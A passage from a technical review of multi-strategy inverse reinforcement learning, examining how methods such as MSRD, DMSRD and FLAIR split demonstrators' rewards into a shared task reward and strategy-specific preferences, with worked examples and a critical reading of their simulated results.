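This does not always ruin the result. Many of the simulated pendulum strategies kept the pendulum at different angles, but the recovered task reward still had a correlation of 0.998 with the true task reward. Two aspects of real training that the derivation leaves out may have helped. A neural network's output in one state is tied to its output in similar states, and policies that have barely begun to learn probably visit many of the same states, whatever strategy they end up with.

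### Shaping that leaks into the task reward

The derivation started from known combined rewards, but inverse reinforcement learning can recover each of them from behaviour only up to potential shaping. Each strategy's recovered reward can therefore contain a different shaping term, and the penalty combines these terms.

A squared penalty averages the shaping terms, and their mean is itself a shaping term whose potential is the mean of the separate potentials. This can weaken the correlation between the task reward and the true reward, but it cannot change which policy is best.

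The median of several shaping terms need not be a shaping term. Suppose a player can move round a loop of three positions, A to B to C and back to A, or stay put. Every move costs 0.1, staying put costs nothing, and γ = 0.9. Three demonstrators all have exactly this reward and no preferences about style, but the observer recovers each one with a different shaping. The potentials for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2 for the first demonstrator, 0, 1 and -1 for the second, and 0, -2 and -1 for the third. The shaping adds these amounts to each move:

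| Move | First | Second | Third | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 | 0.9 | -1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B to C | 0.8 | -1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C to A | -2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the true reward, a player who starts at A does best to stay there, and circling forever has a return of -1. Under the median task reward, circling has a return of about 8 and staying at A has a return of 0, so the split has created a goal that none of the demonstrators had.

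In practice the penalty can reduce such differences, because training does not hold the combined rewards fixed. Shaping does not affect how well a reward fits the demonstrations, so the program can lower the penalty by giving all three demonstrators the same potentials. Removing a potential that all three share would not lower the penalty, because a shared potential stays in R0 and adds nothing to the strategy-only rewards.

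### Assumptions that could rescue the split

Chen and colleagues assume that every demonstration is nearly optimal for the task. This is reasonable for their table-tennis recordings, because they kept only those in which the ball reached the opponent's side. The assumption rules out some bad splits, such as one whose task reward is for missing the table, but it still allows the task reward to include credit for a short backswing that every player takes anyway.

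Near-optimality is also a weak test when actions make little difference. Suppose the balls arrive so gently that 96% to 98% of shots land whatever the player does. Every player is then within 0.02 of the best possible return, whether the reward is for landing the ball or for missing. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of two experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics. They satisfy the rank condition for identifying the reward, yet both are nearly optimal under the negative of that reward. A policy trained on the negative reward does badly in a new environment.

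Penalising large strategy-only rewards is only loosely related to near-optimality. If a_i S_i never exceeds δ in size, replacing R_i with R0 changes any policy's return by at most δ/(1 - γ). A player who is optimal under R_i therefore falls at most 2δ/(1 - γ) short under R0. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, that limit is 1, the same as the reward for landing the ball if a landing earns 1. The bound also requires S_i to be small everywhere, including in states the player never visits, but the penalty doesn't cover those states. Conversely, if topspin lands as often as any other stroke, a player can strongly prefer it and lose nothing under R0, yet the penalty would still push that preference towards zero.

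Variety among the strategies helps to separate the goal from habits only when those habits are uncommon. Suppose 80% of players have a certain habit, and each strategy comes from one player chosen at random. The chance that every strategy includes the habit is 51% with three strategies and about 1% with 20. But the median includes any habit that most of the strategies share. The chance that most strategies share this one is 90% with three strategies, and it approaches certainty as more are added. The mean would include about 80% of the credit for the habit. Human strategies are also less independent than this calculation assumes. In the table-tennis study, every participant watched a video tutorial for each stroke before recording it.

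The variety has to be in the data, because the penalty does not create it. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), some of whom worked on the original method, acknowledge in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* that it does not encourage strategy rewards to encode distinct preferences.

Overlap between the states that different strategies visit is easier to check, because an observer can count the visits in the recordings. But overlap and variety can conflict. Chen and colleagues generated some of their simulated strategies by rewarding programs for reaching states from which a classifier could guess the strategy. This makes the strategies easy to tell apart but keeps them in different states, where the penalty is least able to separate task from strategy. They generated the others by rewarding programs for choosing different actions in the same state.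 These demonstrations suit the split better, because they show how the strategies differ in the same states.

### Preferences and ways of planning

Some differences between demonstrators may not be preferences at all. A table-tennis player who always pushes may like pushing, may be unable to play topspin, or may wrongly believe that topspin usually misses. The additive model represents all three cases as strategy reward, S_i. Chen and colleagues say that people adopt different strategies partly because they cannot compute the best solution to a hard problem and rely on mental shortcuts. On that account, some of what the model represents as a strategic preference is a way of planning.

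*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward R from their *planner* p, the function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R). Any reward is compatible with any policy π, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

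So even perfect knowledge of someone's policy, in every situation, doesn't rule out any reward that person might have. Whatever policy a program chose in trying to help the person, there would be a reward compatible with the person's policy under which the program lost at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

The obvious response is to look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they identify three absurd pairs that are nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

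- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed policy regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is -1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any other explanation needs only a few extra instructions to compute the policy and build one of these pairs, so each absurd pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. It also takes very little code to reverse a sensible explanation by changing the signs of both the reward and the planner. If the demonstrations fit a player who wants to land the ball and plans fairly well, they fit equally well with a player who wants to miss and plans badly to the same degree. Counting a program's running time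 as well as its length does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above but probably not others like them.

The other half of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple rule for telling a bias from a preference.

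These considerations show that a sensible explanation is complex, but they do not show that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. If people have something like a planner and a reward, the shortest description of their behaviour could be a program that contains both. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, and even a small difference can matter. A standard way of favouring simple explanations halves the probability for each extra bit of program, so ten extra bits make an explanation about 1,000 times less likely. The proof limits the difference in length but does not establish which explanation is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann have therefore shown that favouring simplicity is not guaranteed to pick out the sensible explanation, which is weaker than showing that it must fail. The brain may also have no clear boundary between planning and wanting, in which case even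 the shortest program would not supply one.

### Assumptions about what people share

People constantly infer what others want, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and propose finding a small set of them from which the rest could be learned using data. The maximum-entropy model already contains one, since it treats a frequent action as a sign of what the person wants. Preferring small strategy-only rewards is another such assumption.

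Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) make such assumptions explicit in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. They start with a probability distribution over rewards and policies, whose structure expresses how closely they expect the demonstrators or their tasks to be related. Stating this assumption does not make it true, but it lets others see and change it. If changing the assumption greatly changes the inferred goal, most of that goal came from the assumption.

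Models with different assumptions can explain the same difference in behaviour by different causes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), all the experts share their entire reward and differ only in their discount factors. Under that assumption, table-tennis players who go for a quick winner and players who build up a point slowly would have the same reward but discount a point won later by different amounts. Chen and colleagues' model would instead explain the difference with two strategy-only rewards. If both models fit, we cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the players differ in their rewards or in how heavily they discount later points.

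### Evidence from outside the demonstrations

Information about how someone reaches a decision can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She stays in. She might want the money and be going by the odds. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the winning hand. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, reading her code could show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

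For a person, this would require knowing which brain processes correspond to which thoughts. It would be easier to watch Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but point out that it still relies on assumptions about how Alice's choices relate to her wishes.

Changes in behaviour over time also provide evidence. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a demonstrator who is still learning, whereas most IRL methods assume a fixed policy. If a beginner at table tennis gradually stops hitting the net, the early misses look more like lack of skill than a wish to miss. This inference also assumes something, namely that practice brings people closer to what they want, but that is a weaker assumption than that they already play well.

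### Known task rewards

The split is unique if one of its parts is known in advance, because fixing R0 forces g to be zero. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this approach with the roles reversed. They observe one person doing many tasks, each with its own known reward. In each task, the person maximises the sum of that reward and an unknown reward that is the same across all tasks, such as one for courtesy towards pedestrians.

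The strongest result applies when the program can choose the tasks. Suppose the person's own reward for being in some state is 0.3, and the program starts only with the bounds -1 and 1. It offers a choice between staying in that state and moving permanently to a reference state worth 0. With no added task reward, the person stays, so the unknown reward is at least 0. With a task reward of -0.5 for staying, the total is -0.2 and the person leaves, so the unknown reward is at most 0.5. With a task reward of -0.25, the person stays, so the unknown reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each demonstration halves the range for every state at once, and after ten the range is about 0.002 wide.

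This fixes the reward's scale and leaves only a shift undetermined. The known task rewards have a definite unit, and we can infer from the person's choices how much task reward is needed to outweigh the unknown part. We can infer the scale this way even if the person acts optimally.

When the program cannot choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues can only limit how often it goes wrong. The program proposes a policy for each new task, and the person demonstrates a better one whenever the proposal falls short by more than ε. Each correction removes part of the set of rewards that the program still considers possible. If the reward has d unknown components, the number of corrections is at most

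2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065. The program may never identify the reward, because the same task could come up every time. It would then learn to copy the person's behaviour in that task but learn nothing more about the reasons for it.

Chen and colleagues object that in most applications it is unrealistic to know every task reward and its weight relative to the person's preferences. They mention a later version of the method that learns the weight but still needs the task rewards. Their objection is convincing for cooking or flying, where nobody can easily write the goal down, but less so for table tennis, where a camera could check whether the ball landed on the far side. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* that goals are often simple to specify, and that it is harder to describe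 how a robot should behave while pursuing them.

Experiments by Glazer and colleagues show that knowing the task reward is not enough to recover a reusable strategy reward. They gave simulated robot arms a known task, such as closing a drawer, and a hidden preference for moving at a certain speed, then used AIRL to learn a reward for that preference. When AIRL learned from a single task, the robot trained alongside the reward moved at the right speed, but a new robot trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even on the same task. They also tested rewards learned on one kind of task on four other kinds. New robots reached 82% to 93% of the target speed on the original kind of task, but only 20% to 50% on the others. The true preference was the same throughout, so the learned reward must have depended on features of the task it came from. They report that learning from several different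 tasks at once solved this problem.

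## The first splitting method and its simulated tests

In 2020 Chen and colleagues published Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD), a splitting method that builds on AIRL. Other researchers have since extended MSRD and questioned parts of it, so its test results show what was possible in 2020.

### The networks and the loss

MSRD needs recordings labeled by strategy, such as "push" or "topspin". One neural network represents the task reward R0, and a separate network represents each strategy's strategy-only reward S_i. The networks share no parameters. Each strategy also has its own policy π_i, so 20 strategies require 21 reward networks and 20 policies. The researcher sets the weights a_i before training.

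For strategy i, the program adds the two outputs to get the combined reward, R_i = R0 + a_i S_i, and uses it as the score in AIRL's classifier:

D_i(s, a) = exp(R_i(s, a)) / (exp(R_i(s, a)) + π_i(a|s))

Training then minimises the following loss, summed over all strategies:

(average of -log D_i over the demonstrations of strategy i) + (average of -log(1 - D_i) over the behaviour of π_i) + a_i × (average of |S_i|)

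The first two terms are AIRL's own loss, and the third is the penalty that favours small strategy-only rewards.

AIRL's part of the loss already tends to put the reward that the strategies share into R0. Suppose all the weights are 1. When the classifier for strategy i rates a demonstrated action too low, a training step raises both R0 and S_i. If all 20 classifiers rate the same action too low, R0 gets 20 increases and each S_i gets one. If ten strategies lean the pendulum to the left and ten lean it to the right, their effects on R0 cancel, and each strategy's preference for one side stays in its strategy-only reward.

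This may also explain the value of the hopper's task reward, which the penalty alone does not determine when there are only two strategies. If the combined rewards for some action are 3 and 7, simple training steps that start from zero and ignore the penalty give a task reward of 3.33, a third of their sum. The penalty and a real neural network would change this number, but the result would still depend on the training procedure rather than on evidence about the task.

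The penalty also makes the combined rewards fit the demonstrations less well. When a policy matches its demonstrations exactly and D_i is 1/2, AIRL's part of the loss no longer moves S_i, but the penalty still pulls S_i towards zero. This pull is strong if we take the formula literally, give each state-action pair its own value, and average the penalty over the policy's behaviour. Where D_i is 1/2, S_i then rises above zero only if the pair is more than three times as common in the demonstrations as in the policy's behaviour. Without the penalty, S_i would rise if the pair were even slightly more common in the demonstrations.

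### Why the task reward is part of every combined reward

In *distillation*, one network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Chen and colleagues first considered a version of MSRD closer to distillation. Each combined reward R_i had its own network, another network represented the task reward R0, and the penalty was the average size of the difference R_i - R0. The task reward would gradually come to include whatever the combined rewards had in common.

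They rejected this version because it would learn slowly. At the start of training R0 contains nothing useful, yet the penalty pulls every combined reward towards it. R0 can improve only after the combined rewards have started to improve, and until then the penalty slows their improvement.

MSRD therefore uses a "two-column" design that Teh and others had used for policies, in which each task's policy is the sum of a shared policy and a small correction. In MSRD, R0 is part of every combined reward, so each classifier's errors change R0 directly. The change affects only how training proceeds. Any given set of rewards has the same loss in both versions, because a_i|S_i| equals |R_i - R0|.

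### The training loop

After setting up the networks, the program takes the strategies in turn and repeats these steps until the results stop changing:

1. It runs the policy for strategy i and records some trajectories.
2. It draws the same number of trajectories from the demonstrations with that label.
3. It adjusts R0 and S_i to reduce the loss on both sets.
4. It scores the policy's trajectories with the combined reward R_i.
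5. It improves the policy by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for acting randomly.

The bonus in the last step serves the same purpose as the -log π term in AIRL. Because each strategy changes the task reward R0 in turn, R0 can swing back and forth within a round. Chen and colleagues suggest accumulating the changes to R0 and applying them together after going through all the strategies.

### The advantage problem

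AIRL's classifier has a weakness that MSRD inherits. When D reaches 1/2 everywhere, exp(f) equals the demonstrator's probability of taking each action, so the ideal score is

f(s, a) = log π(a|s)

For a maximum-entropy demonstrator at temperature 1, this is the action's advantage, which does not show whether the state itself is good.

For example, suppose an expert at balancing a pendulum makes the right correction 90% of the time, whether the pendulum is tilted by 2 degrees or by 20. The ideal score for the correction is log 0.9, or about -0.11, in both states, even though a true reward equal to minus the angle would be ten times as negative at 20 degrees.

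Fu and colleagues use a small example to show how a reward like this can fail when the environment changes. A robot moves from a central position to either A or B, then returns and chooses again. Returning from A gives a reward of 1 and returning from B gives −1, so the robot should always choose A. A shaped version of this reward gives 1 for the action that leads to A, −1 for the action that leads to B, and 0 for returning. The robot behaves the same way under both. But if someone swaps where the two actions lead, the shaped reward still gives 1 for the action that used to lead to A, so the robot keeps going to B and gets −1 under the original reward each time.

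### AIRL's state-only variant

To separate the reward from the advantage, Fu and colleagues built the score from two networks:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') - h(s)

Here g is the reward and may depend only on the state, while h is a potential that absorbs the shaping. The design works because, if the true reward r depends only on the state and nothing happens by chance, the advantage has the same form:

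r(s) + γV(s') - V(s)

where V is the value of a state. Setting g = r and h = V reproduces the advantage exactly.

To rule out other solutions, Fu and colleagues need a condition on how the states connect. They call two states *linked* if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A also counts as linked to C. If every state is linked to every other, g must equal the true reward up to a constant. The condition fails for the robot that has to move one square at every step on a chequered board. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no white square is linked to a black one. Letting the robot stay where it is would fix this.

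They tested the idea in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where any action taken in one particular state earned a reward of 1. The state-only version recovered this reward up to a constant, but a version whose reward could also depend on the action learned a shaped reward. They then learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, disabled two of its legs, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to crawl and scored 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward. With the reward that could depend on the action, it scored -41 and did not move forward.

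Restricting the reward to states can make imitation worse. When Fu and colleagues used AIRL only to imitate the half-cheetah, a simulated running animal, the version with an unrestricted reward scored 1,840 and the state-only version scored 892. A state-only reward cannot directly represent preferences about actions, such as for gentle movements, and some strategies may consist almost entirely of such preferences.

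The proof also assumes deterministic dynamics. If an action can have several outcomes, its advantage is an average over them, but the score depends on which one occurs. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the classifier may then not reach 1/2 everywhere, and the data may not determine the potential without a further condition on the dynamics. Rawat and Rust describe the separation as only approximate in such environments.

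Even the linking condition may be too weak. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes theoretical cases where it holds but AIRL still does not separate the reward from the dynamics. The paper instead proposes a rank condition, which requires the rank of P - I to be one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix.

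### What the advantage problem means for MSRD

Chen and colleagues do not describe a shaping network for MSRD or for the AIRL baseline. If their rewards could depend on the action, each combined reward would tend towards log π_i, apart from the effect of the penalty, and the task reward would be a compromise between these logarithms. Suppose three strategies push the cart left in some state with probabilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, whose logarithms are -0.36, -0.51 and -2.30. If the task reward is the median of these logarithms, it is -0.51, which shows only that most strategies often push left there. The task reward would be the same in a state where the pendulum had already fallen, if the probabilities were the same.

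Their networks probably took only the state as input, even though their equations include the action. They call the pendulum's reward four-dimensional, and the dimensions are the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and angular speed. The action would be a fifth dimension. Without the action as input, a network cannot represent the advantage, because the advantage differs between actions in the same state.

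But leaving out the action does not ensure that the network learns the true reward. Without a shaping term, once the policy matches the demonstrator, the classifier does best when D averages 1/2 over the actions taken in each state. This sets f close to the typical log-probability of those actions. If the demonstrator acts equally randomly in every state, f is the same everywhere and gives no information about the goal.

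So theory does not predict the correlation of 0.998 that MSRD achieved on the pendulum. The correlation more likely arises before training finishes. Early policies let the pendulum fall and the demonstrators do not, so the classifier learns to give large angles a low score. Training may never reach the point where f becomes flat, because a policy trained on a flat reward would stop balancing the pendulum, and the classifier would then have to score upright positions higher again.

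Fu and colleagues noticed a related problem in AIRL. As the policy improves, the learned reward can lose the signal that guided earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch on the finished reward. They reduced this problem by keeping the policy's trajectories from the previous 20 rounds as examples for the classifier.

A natural fix for MSRD would be to give each strategy its own shaping network h_i, since players with different combined rewards also value states differently. AIRL's theorem would then apply to each combined reward, provided the environment is deterministic, its states are linked, and preferences depend only on the state. The division into task reward and strategy reward would still depend on the penalty.

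*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) mixes a supervised loss into the classifier's training, with a weight between 0 and 1 on the supervision. According to the paper, adversarial training alone does not guarantee that the learned reward agrees with the true one, and a policy that does well under the learned reward may do badly under the true one.

### Generating the strategies

To measure how well MSRD recovers a preference, Chen and colleagues needed demonstrators with known preferences. People often cannot describe their own, so the researchers trained programs to maximise the task reward plus a *diversity reward*. The task reward was minus the angle from upright for the pendulum, and forward speed for the hopper. They used two diversity rewards.

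One came from Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), a method by Eysenbach and others for training programs to behave in different ways without a task. A classifier q tries to guess the strategy z from the current state, and the program earns

log q(z|s) - log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of guessing the strategy without seeing the state. With 20 equally common strategies, p is 0.05. A program in a state where the classifier is 90% sure of its strategy earns log(0.9/0.05), or 2.9. If the classifier can do no better than chance, it earns nothing, and if the classifier gives the right strategy a probability of only 1%, the program loses 1.6.

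Chen and colleagues designed the other reward to make strategies choose different actions in the same state. It adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences between a strategy's policy and each of the other strategies' policies. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 1.76 if one policy pushes left 90% of the time and another 10%, and zero if they push left equally often. Since the reward depends on the state and the policies but not on the action just taken, a program can also collect it by moving to states where the strategies already differ.

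They chose 20 of the resulting strategies for the pendulum, including some that balanced it by moving the cart back and forth instead of holding it at an angle. For the hopper they chose hopping and crawling, which they describe as the two most significant.

These demonstrations suit MSRD unusually well because Chen and colleagues added the diversity reward to the task reward using the same weighted sum that MSRD assumes. The tests can show whether the method recovers a sum when there is one, but not how it performs when preferences combine in some other way. For instance, a table-tennis player's style preference might not be a fixed bonus added to the reward for landing the ball. The player might care about topspin only when the ball is certain to land, or use whichever stroke is easiest as long as the ball lands often enough.

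### How well MSRD recovered the task reward

Chen and colleagues added noise to the behaviour of policies from different strategies to produce both good and bad performances. They then scored the resulting trajectories with the recovered reward and the true reward to compare the two.

| Task | Strategies | MSRD | AIRL on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 20 | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Hopper | 2 | 0.943 | 0.89 |

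Unlike the baseline, MSRD has strategy labels and 20 policies as well as a separate task reward, so the large difference on the pendulum does not isolate the effect of splitting the reward.

To test the strategy rewards, Chen and colleagues also trained AIRL separately on each of the 20 strategies. Each resulting reward should combine the task goal with a preference for one strategy. If those preferences roughly cancel, the average of the 20 rewards would be close to the task reward. They do not report how well this average correlates with the true task reward. If the correlation were close to 0.998, most of the improvement would be due to the labels and not to the joint training.

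According to the caption of their plot, they also rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1 for each strategy. If they did this before calculating the correlations, the rescaling would hide any bias towards particular strategies. Suppose two strategies each have a poor trajectory with a true return of 10 and a good one with a true return of 20. A recovered reward gives the first strategy's trajectories 1 and 2, and the second's 11 and 12. The correlation over all four trajectories is only 0.1, because the recovered reward is much higher for the second strategy. Rescaling each strategy separately raises the correlation to 1. A main purpose of the split is to remove such bias, so the test should be able to detect it.

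AIRL would have had the same advantage from the rescaling but still reached only 0.51. Each method also has only one correlation per task, with no indication of how much it varied between training runs.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the pendulum's task reward against the angle, with the other three variables at zero, and it peaked near upright, as expected. The task reward was larger in magnitude than the strategy-only rewards, which they take as support for their assumption that demonstrators put the task first. This is weak evidence, because the penalty makes the strategy-only rewards small whether or not that assumption is true.

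### How well MSRD recovered the strategy rewards

On the pendulum, the average correlation with the true diversity rewards was 0.779 for MSRD and 0.635 for AIRL trained on one strategy at a time. The correlations varied widely between strategies, with standard deviations of 0.239 for MSRD and 0.324 for AIRL.

A paired t-test gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.043, meaning that an advantage for MSRD at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if there were no real difference. A two-tailed test, which also allows for AIRL being better, would give 0.086, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The published figures imply an average improvement of 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from about -0.02 to 0.31. The test treats the 20 strategies as independent, although in MSRD they all share one task network.

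The separate AIRL rewards also include the goal, so a fairer test would compare them with MSRD's combined rewards, or subtract the known task reward from the AIRL rewards before calculating the correlation.

On the hopper, the correlations were 0.85 for hopping and 0.93 for crawling, compared with 0.80 and 0.82 for AIRL. Chen and colleagues did not test for significance here because there were only two strategies.

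They also checked whether each strategy-only reward gave its highest score to its own strategy. On the pendulum, 16 of the 20 did, compared with about one expected by chance. The plotted curves are consistent with this: one strategy's reward was higher for leaning left and another's for leaning right, matching their demonstrations. These results are better evidence than the t-test that the strategy-only rewards contain information about style. But DIAYN is designed to make strategies easy to tell apart, and people's habits may be less distinct.

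### Labels and other baselines

Chen and colleagues compared MSRD only with AIRL. They left out older IRL methods because those need carefully designed features, whereas MSRD and AIRL learn from raw states. The exclusion is reasonable, but the tests don't show how MSRD compares with other ways of using the labels, or with a version of AIRL that includes the shaping network.

The program also received the correct label for every demonstration. In his thesis, Chen calls this requirement a "clear drawback". People can easily tell hopping from crawling, but a demonstration may mix several strategies, and it is hard to estimate how much of each it contains. He suggests either inferring the labels before running MSRD or adjusting each demonstration's mixture while learning the rewards.

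## Later methods: unlabelled, offline and imperfect demonstrations

MSRD requires a correct label for every demonstration, an environment for training its policies, and demonstrators who do the task well. Real data rarely meet all three conditions. Members of the same research group have since published methods that each drop only one of them.

### New demonstrations without labels

Suppose a robot learns table tennis from one person after another. Nobody labels the strokes, and retraining the whole system after each lesson would be slow. Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay (2022) proposed Dynamic Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (DMSRD) for this situation in *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*. Chen and colleagues then developed it into FLAIR (Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning), which works in nearly the same way.

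Both methods first try to reproduce a new demonstration by blending policies that the program already has. The blend, called a *policy mixture*, takes a weighted average of the actions that the existing policies would choose:

action = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + ... + w_M a_M

The weights cannot be negative, and they add up to 1. If the topspin policy would raise the paddle by 10 cm and the slice policy would lower it by 6 cm, a mixture with equal weights raises it by 2 cm. An average can be much worse than either of its parts, since a driver who averages steering left and steering right around a tree will hit the tree. The program therefore runs each mixture to see where it leads. For every new demonstration, it goes through these steps:

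1. It tries random sets of weights, up to 2,000 of them on the pendulum, and estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the states in the demonstration and the states that each mixture visits.
2. If the best mixture has a divergence below a threshold ε, the program stores its weights and creates no new strategy.
3. Otherwise it uses AIRL to train a new reward and policy on this demonstration alone.
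4. If the new policy matches the demonstration better than the best mixture does, the demonstration becomes the "pure" example of a new strategy. If not, the program keeps the mixture.
5. It updates the task reward, the strategy-only rewards and the policies.

In the last step, the MSRD loss uses only the pure demonstrations. FLAIR created an average of 6.3 strategies from ten pendulum demonstrations. It created an average of 3.3 from ten demonstrations of a two-legged walking robot, so the walker's task reward came from about a third of the demonstrations.

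The threshold now determines how finely the program divides the demonstrations into strategies, and the task reward depends on that division. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 1.0 for the pendulum by watching videos to see how closely the mixtures resembled the demonstrations. Their estimate of the divergence is noisy on that scale. In one run, the estimate for the best mixture was -2.85 for one of the demonstrations. A true Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so the error was at least 2.85, nearly three times the threshold.

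The order of the demonstrations matters too. A push has to become a strategy if it arrives first, even though it might have been close enough to a mixture of topspin and slice if it had arrived after them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative early demonstrations can bias the task reward, and suggest using later policies to reinterpret earlier demonstrations.

FLAIR was also tested on 100 demonstrations made from five basic policies and 95 random mixtures of them. Five strategies would have been enough, but FLAIR created 17 for the pendulum, 10 for a simulated spacecraft landing and 6 for the walker.

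### A loss that keeps strategy rewards distinct

DMSRD and FLAIR add a loss, called *between-class discrimination*, to make the strategy-only rewards differ from one another, which MSRD's penalty does not do. Write G_j(τ) for the return of trajectory τ under the strategy-only reward S_j, τ_j for the pure demonstration of strategy j, and w_ij for the weight of strategy j in demonstration i. For each strategy, the loss adds up the following over all demonstrations:

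(exp(G_j(τ_i)) - w_ij exp(G_j(τ_j)))²

This is zero when G_j(τ_i) = G_j(τ_j) + log w_ij. Under the topspin reward, a demonstration that is half topspin should therefore have a return 0.69 lower than the pure topspin demonstration, and one that is 10% topspin should have one 2.3 lower. If the weight is zero, the loss pushes the return as low as possible.

Chen and colleagues derive this relation from the maximum-entropy model, but their proof assumes its crucial step, that a demonstration with weight w is w times as probable as the pure one. Averaging actions gives no reason to expect this. In their own example, mixing topspin and slice produces a push-like stroke, which a topspin player might never make. The loss is better understood as a way to force the rewards apart than as a consequence of the model.

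It also has little effect when returns are very negative. If S_j gives every demonstration a return of -10, each squared term is at most about 0.000000002, so the loss is almost zero even though S_j doesn't distinguish between the demonstrations. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Chen and colleagues used, a reward of -0.1 per step is enough to produce such a return. The penalty on large strategy-only rewards discourages this drift only weakly, because its weight in their experiments was 0.01.

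In the DMSRD tests, every strategy-only reward gave its highest score to its own pure demonstration, whereas MSRD's rewards did so for 57% of the pendulum demonstrations. The test was easier for DMSRD because it covered only the six or so demonstrations that DMSRD had turned into strategies, and DMSRD had been trained on the same distinction.

Jayanthi and colleagues also say that the loss forces shared information into the task reward. Chen and colleagues found no such effect when they removed the loss from FLAIR on the pendulum. The learned task reward's correlation with the true one was 0.954 without the loss and 0.953 with it. Adding the loss did improve the policies' average return from -129.6 to -38.5, so it seems to help the program imitate individual strategies but not learn a more accurate task reward.

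### FLAIR's simulated results

Chen and colleagues compared FLAIR with AIRL and MSRD on the pendulum, spacecraft landing (Lunar Lander) and Bipedal Walker tasks. They generated ten demonstrations for each task by combining the task reward with the DIAYN diversity reward, and ran each method three times. For this comparison, they trained a separate AIRL model on each demonstration. The table gives the average true return of the resulting policies (higher is better).

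| Task | AIRL | MSRD | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | -172.7 | -166.4 | -38.5 |
| Lunar Lander | -7,418.1 | -9,895.3 | -6,346.6 |
| Bipedal Walker | -30,637.2 | -74,166.0 | -7,064.0 |

On two of the three tasks, MSRD earned a lower return than AIRL, even though it had the correct labels and could share information between strategies. The returns come from the policies that each method trained alongside its rewards, so a low return need not mean that the reward was wrong. In MSRD, each policy learns from a reward that changes whenever another strategy updates R0, which may slow learning. Chen and colleagues gave every method the same number of practice episodes as FLAIR, and MSRD may have needed more. FLAIR's lead over AIRL on Lunar Lander was not statistically significant.

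The earlier DMSRD paper ranks the two baselines differently on Lunar Lander. It has the same figure for MSRD but gives AIRL a return of -11,546.0, which would put MSRD ahead. That number also appears in the table as AIRL's log-likelihood on the pendulum, so one of the entries is probably a copying error. The FLAIR paper has different values for both entries. The pendulum results for DMSRD and FLAIR are identical, so they count as one experiment.

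To test the task rewards, Chen and colleagues collected 10,000 trajectories from policies at different stages of training. This time they trained a single AIRL model on all the demonstrations. For the pendulum baselines, they report test statistics instead of correlations, so the correlations below are approximate values implied by those statistics.

| Task | AIRL on all the data | MSRD | FLAIR |
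|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | about 0.78 | about 0.92 | 0.953 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.502 | 0.586 | 0.614 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.281 | 0.401 | 0.582 |

Splitting the reward improved the correlation on every task. But MSRD's lead over AIRL on the pendulum was only about 0.14, compared with 0.49 in 2020. The new test had 10 strategies instead of 20 and different test trajectories. MSRD's near-perfect score in 2020 evidently depended as much on these test choices as on the method.

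All of FLAIR's leads in this table are statistically significant at the 1% level, but the test treats the 10,000 trajectories as independent and does not account for how much the rewards vary between training runs. That variation could matter a great deal for a lead as small as 0.614 against 0.586.

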